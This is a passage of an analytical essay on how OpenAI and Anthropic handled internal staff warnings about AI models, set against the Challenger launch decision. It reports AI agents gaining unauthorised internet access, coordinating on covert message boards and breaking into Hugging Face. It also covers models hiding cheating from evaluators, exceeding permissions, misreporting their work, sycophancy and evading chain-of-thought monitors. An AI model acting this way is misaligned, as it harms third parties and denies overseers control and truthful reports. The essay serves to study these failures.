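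The memo is the clearest example from 2024 of a specific internal warning that reached people with authority and, by its author's account, got him into trouble. But it was about theft and contained nothing about the models' goals. Security affects how a company handles misalignment, as the stolen weights in *AI 2027* show, but a company could have poor security and a perfectly aligned model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, worked on governance at OpenAI until he resigned in the spring of 2024. He told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. That August, in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), he said that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left, that OpenAI was not ready for AGI, and that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research about its risks. OpenAI did not comment.

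His charge of unreadiness is a forecast. The claim of a chilling effect is about procedure, and someone could check it by comparing the papers staff submitted for approval with those the company released.

Kokotajlo also came closest to describing evidence about a particular model. He told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed that it had. By Kokotajlo's account, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

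Such strange behaviour is ambiguous evidence. A chatbot that is rude or threatening to users is not doing what its developers intended, but the cause might be that it was an early version that hadn't finished training. If the board saw the reports and let the launch go ahead, this may be a case of overruling such evidence. However, Kokotajlo mainly objected that Microsoft hadn't asked first. That objection holds whatever was wrong with Bing, and it is much easier to prove than misalignment.

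Of the researchers who left, William Saunders looks most like the researcher with the 40 transcripts, because he worked on interpretability in the Superalignment team. He resigned in February 2024. In September he testified to a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods OpenAI had security weaknesses that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He said he had resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own, and he thought AGI might arrive in as little as three years. He also said that OpenAI's new model o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. This was evidence about a model, but it concerned how people might misuse the model, and a perfectly obedient model would be just as dangerous in that respect.

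Saunders had studied the internals of models at OpenAI, so the Senate hearing was a good opportunity to report any feature or probe reading that suggested a model was deceiving people. He reported none. His testimony included a complaint about security that OpenAI could check and a forecast that nobody could check yet.

### Could they have had evidence and kept quiet?

The researchers may have known more than they said. Employees of AI companies promise to protect confidential information, which includes unreleased test results. A former researcher can complain publicly about computing budgets with little legal risk, but she might be sued for publishing transcripts from an internal model. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, people who criticised the company also risked losing their shares. So the public complaints would probably be mostly about resources and culture even if some researchers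 had been worried about a model.

But several people did talk despite these rules. Kahn's six sources, who spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, told him about refused requests for graphics processors. His article doesn't report any of them mentioning a suppressed finding. That doesn't prove much, because he was asking about computing power, but a suppressed warning about a dangerous model would have been a much bigger story, so they had some reason to mention one if they knew of one.

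The researchers are also unlikely to have found dramatic evidence, given the models of the time. OpenAI's best released model when the Superalignment team closed was a version of GPT-4, which could not do long tasks on its own. Amodei said the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone to a significant degree. That is broadly right about the kind of scheming described in the memo about Agent-4, though it may be a little too sweeping. There may have been little to find, but weaker signs, like the researcher's 40 transcripts, could easily have existed without anyone thinking them worth a resignation.

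I think these people most likely left for the reasons they gave. If so, leadership overruled Leike on budgets and priorities, and sidelined his team by withholding the computing power it needed for research. It didn't overrule a finding, because with so little of it the team had produced few findings that could have troubled anyone. For a company that wants to avoid awkward evidence, withholding computing power is easier than ignoring a memo, but OpenAI may just have wanted the chips for something else.

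### Later departures

Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI at the end of 2024, worked on its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that she said in her resignation message that she could do more for safety from outside and that the culture had shifted since many important colleagues left. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* describes her resignation as one of a series by people who complained about culture and a lack of investment in safety.

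In May 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she left after the company had disbanded two of its safety teams, according to Courthouse News. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that OpenAI let members of her team look for other jobs inside the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She also worried that the new board members lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In cross-examination, a lawyer asked her whether she understood that developing AI takes massive computing power, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. OpenAI's best general defence is that it can't carry out its mission without the money and computing power that products and partners bring in. But this doesn't explain why it had to close her team, which presumably used very little of either.

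Campbell's complaint was about reorganisation. A company that reorganises can lose people who might have raised warnings, even if it dismisses none of them. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI, but the jury was deciding Musk's legal claims, so its verdict does not rule out that OpenAI neglected its safety teams.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got far more attention than any of these. His post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), although people often call him a safety researcher. He had been at Anthropic for four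 months. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in oversight.

So he came close to calling his own warning a forecast. He mentioned evaluation awareness, which he called "just a daily fact" of working with these models, but he didn't connect it to a decision that Anthropic had got wrong. An executive who wanted to act on his resignation would have had no particular model to examine.

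David Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 is harder for a company to dismiss, because he knew the procedures he was criticising. According to The Indian Express, he had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Robinson calls this trial and error and says the time for it is over. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited the Hugging Face break-in and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Nuclear plants and airlines build in backups so that one failed machine or human mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He argued that AI companies have far less redundancy, even though losing control of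 AI could do more harm than any single meltdown.

These incidents involve real models, and the agents' behaviour may well be evidence of misalignment. Robinson, however, used them to criticise procedure and culture, arguing that a switch which fails when needed is a bad switch whatever the agent was trying to do. OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and pointed to its willingness to pause. But its best-known pauses came after something had gone wrong, which is the pattern Robinson was describing. To rebut him, the company would need to show that it typically takes precautions before an incident, as it did with Astra's restricted release.

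A reasonable defence of iterative deployment is that real use exposes faults no laboratory test would find. The method worked well enough when chatbots gave bad advice, but it is a poor one for failures the company can't reverse, and Robinson thinks such failures are getting closer.

### How much a resignation tells outsiders

A resignation can show that someone sincerely holds a view, especially if leaving was expensive. Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and he pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. This is a good answer to people who dismiss talk of extinction as marketing, but it has no bearing on whether he is right. He also still has a financial interest in the industry because he holds shares in OpenAI.

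Outsiders also hear from an unrepresentative group. If 2% of a company's 1,000 researchers think it is reckless, 20 people could resign in protest, one every few weeks for more than a year. Newspaper readers would hear from all of them and from almost none of the other 980, because satisfied employees rarely say so in public. A few did speak at the Musk trial, where OpenAI's "chief futurist" was among several witnesses who pushed back on Musk's claims, which included the charge that the company had abandoned its safety commitments (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*). They had their own reasons to disagree with him, since most people want to think well of their employer and some of them own part of it.

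The departure of nearly half the AGI safety staff, by Kokotajlo's count, is better evidence than any single resignation, because ordinary turnover would rarely remove so many people in a few months. But the departures weren't independent, since many of these people were colleagues and friends who had been through the same fight over Altman, and some left after the company broke up their teams. Outsiders may learn little more from ten resignations over one reorganisation than from two or three.

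Some of those who stayed at AI companies were also worried. After Coxon resigned, two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with much of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers have only methods that "nudge" AIs towards better behaviour, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development, and most of them presumably stayed in their jobs.

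Hubinger and Coxon seem to hold similar views about the danger, so one staying and the other leaving reflects where each thought he could be useful more than how worried he was. Robinson told readers that he felt he should have stayed and fought to change OpenAI's thinking, but that the pace of work there made this next to impossible. Leaving gave him an audience, but he won't be there to ask what the next strange result in a model's logs means.

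## How did companies handle internal warnings about particular models in 2025 and 2026?

The people who left OpenAI in 2024 mostly complained about the company. In several cases since then, staff at OpenAI or Anthropic noticed something odd about a particular model, and enough is public to say roughly what they saw and how their employer responded.

### The GPT-4o update that felt slightly off

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Four days later it started withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained how this had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so this was misalignment, although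 nobody suggests that GPT-4o was scheming.

Before a launch, OpenAI runs automatic tests, including some for dangerous answers. Experienced staff also spend a lot of time talking to the model, in what they call "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users try the update in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the old version.

The automatic tests of the GPT-4o update mostly looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't mention sycophancy by name, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the launch process included no test for it.

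The testers' unease had an obvious harmless explanation. Updates often change how a model sounds, and people who have spent months with the old version may prefer it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company launched the update because users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI says "we" made this decision and doesn't name the people involved.

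OpenAI later said that launching the update despite its testers' unease was the wrong call. It is harder to say whether the decision was unreasonable at the time. The testers had no measurement to back up their concern, and OpenAI hasn't published how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about most of those updates, their unease is weak evidence of a problem.

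The clearer mistake was to treat the A/B test as an answer to the testers' warnings. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this helped cause the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them. The A/B test also measured what users preferred, so a sycophantic model would pass it at least as easily as a good one.

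Suppose one update in ten is sycophantic, and testers say something feels off about 60% of the sycophantic updates and 20% of the sound ones. A complaint from them raises the probability of sycophancy from 10% to 25%. If users like 90% of sycophantic updates and 80% of sound ones, a good A/B result then raises the probability slightly further, to 27%, so anyone who was reassured by that result was mistaken.

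Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its tests and metrics over the testers' vibe checks. The company could have asked the testers what felt off, written test questions about it and launched a week later. A week's delay would have done little harm, since this was a routine update and OpenAI had made five major ones to GPT-4o in less than a year. The possible harm from launching was much larger because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

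By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. It also promised that behaviour problems such as deception could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression. OpenAI had previously used its deception tests mostly to track progress.

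### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face break-in

Unlike the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI could undo in a day, its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was irreversible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), its staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. The later signs came from ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI runs the test with some safeguards switched off to measure a model's full ability.

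| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | No recorded decision to stop |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about probing of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was also using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
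| 5 July | After a server failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations |

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and worked out the next day that its own agents were probably responsible.

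The message board must have looked fairly innocent in May. It began when agents couldn't find files they needed for their tasks and left notes asking other agents for them, such as "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" But the internet access was a fault whatever the agents were after, and someone could have treated it as a breach of the rules without any theory about the model's goals.

Not acting on this may have made the model worse. The research model that did most of the hacking in July was in training while agents had the message board and the unintended internet access. Agents running on it set up a new board the day after the tests restarted. OpenAI later reviewed the chains of thought from the training runs behind the incident and found that cheating had increased as the runs went on. A halt in late May might therefore have changed what the model learned as well as closing a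 security gap.

The decision of 27 June comes closest to overruling a warning. The on-call staff had a good harmless explanation for an alarm about network probing during ExploitGym, because a hacking test is supposed to make a model hack. But that doesn't explain why the agents were probing OpenAI's own research environment, and the responders already knew the agents were using a server there to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone arguing to stop the run, so the on-call staff may have overruled an alarm rather than a colleague.

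By 5 July, security had clearly gone badly wrong. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet know about the message board or realise why it mattered that the agents were communicating. But one team had seen the board in May, and responders had found it again on 27 June. The warning never reached the leaders, so they can't have overruled it, but the effect was the same because the tests went ahead.

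OpenAI responded to the July discovery by fixing the weaknesses that the agents had used. That would have been enough if the problem was in the software, but agents inclined to look for ways around any obstacle could be expected to find another way. They found one about a day after the restart. The restart was therefore a fairly good test of the two explanations, but OpenAI didn't notice the result until 19 July.

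OpenAI now concedes that, with hindsight, some "early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. This defence is fair to some extent, because the company's account focuses on alarms that turned out to matter, and the on-call staff may have dealt with many others that didn't. But hindsight is a poor excuse for the restart, since OpenAI already knew on 5 July that it had lost control of a server.

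In June OpenAI had not thought it necessary to stop any tests, but it responded much more strongly after 20 July. It blocked all runs of ExploitGym, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It then paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements. An unnamed source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said that the break-in had changed how the companies thought about scaling safely, and that there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers.

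### Two employees write to the executives

Months earlier, two employees had emailed OpenAI's top executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (*New York Times*). The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the article's text in DT Next. The two employees say that no additional security protocols followed.

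They warned about poor monitoring and, as far as the article shows, had no evidence that any model was misaligned. This should have made the warning easier to act on, because an executive could have asked for a list of test runs and checked which of them anyone was watching, without judging whether a model was misaligned. The reply about release dates explained why delay would be expensive but did not address whether the monitoring was good enough.

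OpenAI's own investigation largely supports the employees. The company uses an automatic review system in its products but was not running it in these tests. When it later applied the system to some transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions, according to OpenAI's incident report. The models had also written openly in their chains of thought about trying to hide their cheating from the evaluator, so a monitor that read the reasoning would have found plenty of evidence. But the monitor would only have raised alarms, and the on-call staff had already let a run continue after an alarm.

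An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the *Times* that the company was committed to safety, took security reports and concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He also said the company recognised "a need to move faster" on security. His comments, as DT Next printed them, do not address the two emails or the reply to them.

The reporters saw the messages themselves, which is better evidence than someone's memory. Their account of what happened afterwards relies on employees who weren't authorised to speak. Two of them said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and that the company dismissed these or acted too slowly. The *Times* is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

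OpenAI didn't always welcome proof either. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron showed that they could break into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. According to employees, Stuckey and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made many of the company's day-to-day security decisions.

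### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the GPT-6.1 Astra release. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's safety team had found that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

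This evidence was ambiguous too. Jain said that GPT-6.1 had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to do less work when a task gets hard. A model that has learned to persist may well keep going when it ought to stop and ask, so GPT-6.1's overstepping could have been a side effect of making it more useful. The inaccurate reports are harder to explain this way. The model could have learned to conceal things, or only to sound as if it had finished.

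But OpenAI didn't need to know which explanation was right, because customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its permissions and then misdescribes its work. The researcher with the 40 transcripts had a harder case to make, because if her probe was reacting to the vocabulary of test files, there was much less reason for alarm. A warning is more likely to prevail when the company wouldn't want to sell the product even if the harmless explanation were true.

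Shelving the model was also a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and customers could still get GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model whose prices appear in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An October release would have been awkward anyway, because on 25 September OpenAI had disclosed the DNS breach by a different model, whose training run went on for about two and a half hours before it stopped, according to Mint.

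It isn't clear who made the final decision on GPT-6.1. According to DT Next, the concerns came from OpenAI's researchers. Jain was willing to discuss them with a newspaper, which suggests that the leadership supported them.

Before the replacement model came out, OpenAI spent much of its 11-day halt on containment. It set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted reinforcement learning on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The frontier models now trained without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training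 AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

These repairs make it harder for a badly behaved model to do damage, but they don't address the complaint about GPT-6.1, which was that it behaved badly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a new Sol on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI disclosed these problems, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception".

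OpenAI made these comparisons with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 may still behave much better than the shelved GPT-6.1. Failing to mention an obstacle may also be less serious than misreporting an action. Even so, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, and seven weeks later released a model that was worse than Astra in a similar respect. Outsiders would need scores for all three models on the same test to know whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or had become more willing to accept it.

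OpenAI had commercial reasons to accept it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. thezvi thinks even the unchanged scores are bad news, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve. The increase in evaluation awareness gives his view some support, because if GPT-6.2 recognises more of the tests than its predecessor did, an equal score is weaker evidence that it is equally safe.

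### Three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic reportedly reversed three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can reverse training by loading an earlier copy and continuing from there. They lose the time and computing power used since that copy was saved.

If the report is right, the company acted on a warning before releasing the model. But without details of what staff had noticed and who gave the order, it is hard to say whether the evidence was ambiguous or someone had simply found a mistake in the training setup. A mistake would be easier to act on, since correcting it requires no debate about the model's motives.

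Three days of training is also a small loss. In the earlier example, a halt was justified if the probability of misalignment was above 5%. If losing three days is a tenth as bad as that halt, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and a fairly weak warning would be enough.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed Mythos Preview's chain of thought to the signal used to judge it in around 8% of training episodes, which risks the kind of concealment described earlier. This was at least the second independent incident of this kind at Anthropic. Redwood Research argues that the same sort of failure in a more powerful system would jeopardize the safe development of AI.

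In a risk update, Anthropic acknowledged finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview, but did not believe they posed significant safety risks. It judged the model to be the best-aligned it had released so far, but noted that it sometimes took "concerning actions" to get around obstacles to a task.

Both judgements may be correct, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools suggested that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested without writing this down, so someone who read only the chain of thought would have missed it. The harmless explanation is that a capable model often notices when a situation is artificial and sees no need to mention it, but it would be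 worrying if the model behaved well because it had noticed.

Anthropic has also published warnings about its models and then failed to prevent the behaviour they described. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models.

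Anthropic could fairly say that it didn't know the models could reach the internet, because someone had misconfigured another company's environment. But a developer that knows its models will do harmful things to finish a task has a particular reason to check what they are connected to, especially when it has deliberately switched off their cyber safeguards. Staff had measured and documented this behaviour, but that doesn't seem to have changed how carefully anyone checked the test environment.

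### The staff who doubt that unreleased models can be released safely

On 24 November 2026 Axios published the article by Mills cited in earlier sections, about employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who fear that unreleased models are too unsafe. Unlike in the other cases, there is no decision to examine yet, because the companies are still arguing about what to do.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that some sources described testing in which the systems had become difficult, or at times impossible, to control. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some employees think the problems can still be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. They also disagree about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several worry that executives have become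 "out of touch" with how serious the risks are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*.

The sources raise concerns about the cover stories mentioned earlier and about reinforcement learning, which can teach an advanced model to game its tests and get around its restrictions. Ordinary reward hacking could cause either problem. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good will learn to write it, even if it has nothing in particular to hide.

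OpenAI and Anthropic didn't dismiss the concerns. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and told Axios that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Business Today reports that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security. But in these replies, neither company said whether anyone had tried to stop work on a particular model, or what the answer had been. IBTimes UK notes that the article includes no response from executives to the charge that they would put profits first.

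More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, but because they are anonymous, it's hard to know how much their agreement strengthens the evidence. Business Today describes them as people familiar with internal discussions. Someone can be familiar with a discussion about a model without having seen the model's transcripts, and if ten people heard about the same alarming test at the same meeting, their accounts amount to one observation. Readers can't tell how many of the sources work at each company, or how many saw a model's behavior firsthand.

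The employees have good reason to stay anonymous, since they could lose their jobs. Representative Greg Casar said that the American people "deserve to hear directly" from them, but speaking publicly would require them to identify themselves and probably disclose confidential test results.

Other evidence supports some of what they say. A week before the article appeared, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. This makes it easier to believe that the company's unreleased models are also harder to monitor, but the claim that they are sometimes impossible to control needs separate evidence. Transcripts would help, as would an outside evaluator's confirmation that the tests took place.

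Many of the remarks in the coverage are about future models or about the companies, such as the fear that executives will choose profits. Tom's Hardware quotes a researcher who predicts that if companies make models smarter than people, these models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". That could be right even if every current model is honest. The article's claims about how existing models behave are the ones that ought to affect a decision about releasing them, and outsiders have the least information about those.

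A company's decision to keep a model private also doesn't necessarily mean that somebody raised an alarm. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on an Anthropic model that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Anthropic had no plans to release it, and explained that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to sell. Its staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The outcome might look much the same if the employees who want to keep dangerous models internal succeeded.

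### Which warnings got through?

The safety team's objections to GPT-6.1 Astra rested on test results, while GPT-4o's testers had only a feeling. But companies did not always listen when staff had measurements. OpenAI had solid evidence on 5 July that it had lost control of a server, and it restarted the tests two days later. Its response probably depended on what staff had measured. Tests of GPT-6.1 showed that the model's behavior fell short of a standard for release, whereas in July staff had found damage to a server, which they repaired.

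Companies seem more likely to act on a warning after a public incident. The warnings about GPT-4o came before users noticed anything, and the other warnings that OpenAI failed to act on in time all came before 21 July 2026, when it admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI was already under scrutiny for two escapes when it shelved GPT-6.1. Anthropic's reversal on Mythos Preview would be an exception, since it came months before either company disclosed a break-in. The reversal required little sacrifice, which may explain it, but stopping one ExploitGym run on 27 June would also have required little sacrifice.

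Who has the authority to stop work also matters. GPT-4o's testers could comment on the update, but they had no formal power to block it on their impressions alone. The on-call staff in June could recommend stopping the run, but apparently nobody had told them that agents passing notes to each other was a reason to do so. OpenAI has since said that it will define which behaviour staff must escalate and clarify who can pause the affected work, which suggests that neither was clear before. The two employees who complained about monitoring reached people with enough authority to delay the tests, but those people put the release schedule first. A clear right to stop the work would have helped in June, but it would have helped the two employees only if someone other than those executives had held it.

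These few cases are not a representative sample. Outsiders tend to hear about a warning if the company ignored it and something went wrong, or if the company heeded it and wants credit. Newspapers usually had nothing to report when managers overruled a warning about a model that turned out to be fine, or halted work over a false alarm. OpenAI could make the June decision easier to judge by publishing how many such alarms its on-call staff had investigated that year and how many had turned out to be harmless.

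## Why do organisations set aside ambiguous warnings?

On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people at three sites discussed by telephone whether to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, wanted to wait because the forecast was for freezing weather. Thiokol's managers overruled them, and NASA went ahead with the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

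A presidential commission questioned the participants and published their charts, so outsiders know much more about this decision than about any of those at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What the engineers could and couldn't show

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster and kept hot gas from escaping. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary one behind it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reproduces his testimony, in which he compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

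His main evidence came from a launch in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature so far. Hot gas had got past the primary ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Nobody knew how the rings would behave at lower temperatures, so the engineers recommended not launching below 53°F.

NASA's managers weren't persuaded. Somebody pointed out that a launch at 75°F had also left soot behind an O-ring. Boisjoly replied that the cold launch had left much more. When they asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Since October, he and a colleague had been trying to get better data on the rings' resilience.

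Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, had reasonable objections to Thiokol's proposed minimum temperature for the joints. NASA had flown 24 times without one, and Thiokol was proposing it the night before a launch. In two tests, O-rings had sealed at 30°F, although not in a real joint. George Hardy, another NASA manager, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but wouldn't go against it. Hardy thought the secondary ring would hold if gas got past the primary one.

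Thiokol's managers and engineers then asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. Its managers said the cold was still a concern but the data were inconclusive.

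Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that a booster was ready to fly. That night, without his noticing the change, he and his colleagues looked for proof that it would fail. They couldn't have found any. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals had held, apparently meaning the other five joints of the same type on *Challenger*'s boosters. Even on this flight, which killed everyone on board, a prediction that the cold would make these joints fail would have been wrong about five of the six.

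### The flights left off the chart

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. One chart in the discussion showed only the seven earlier flights with damaged O-rings. The flight at 53°F had three damaged rings, the one at 75°F had two, and the five in between had one each. The chart makes damage look about as likely in warm weather as in cold. Cherry reprints it in *Challenger*, with the introduction to a 1989 paper by Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley.

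The people who drew the graph left out the 16 flights without damage because they thought those flights gave no information about temperature's effect. But all 16 had launched at 66°F or above. In the full set of 23 flights, all four launches below 65°F had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 250.

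Dalal and his colleagues used the 23 flights to estimate how the risk changed with temperature. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the launch-time forecast they used. Waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk to about 2%. These figures are uncertain, because no shuttle had flown below 53°F and the statisticians had to extend the trend by 22 degrees. But even half that risk would have justified waiting for a warmer day.

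Drawing the full chart took no special skill. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reports in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, made one after the accident. Rushing to meet a deadline they had set themselves, Thiokol's engineers had divided up the charts and faxed them without going over them together.

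The researcher with the 40 transcripts may have made the same mistake. She read the transcripts her probe flagged and found cheating in a dozen of them, or 30%, but she didn't read the other 960. If the model also cheated in 30% of those, the probe score is unrelated to the cheating. If it cheated in only 1%, the two are closely linked and she has a much stronger case. She could check a random sample of the 960 in a few days, without a halt or extra computing power.

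### Did the managers know what they were risking?

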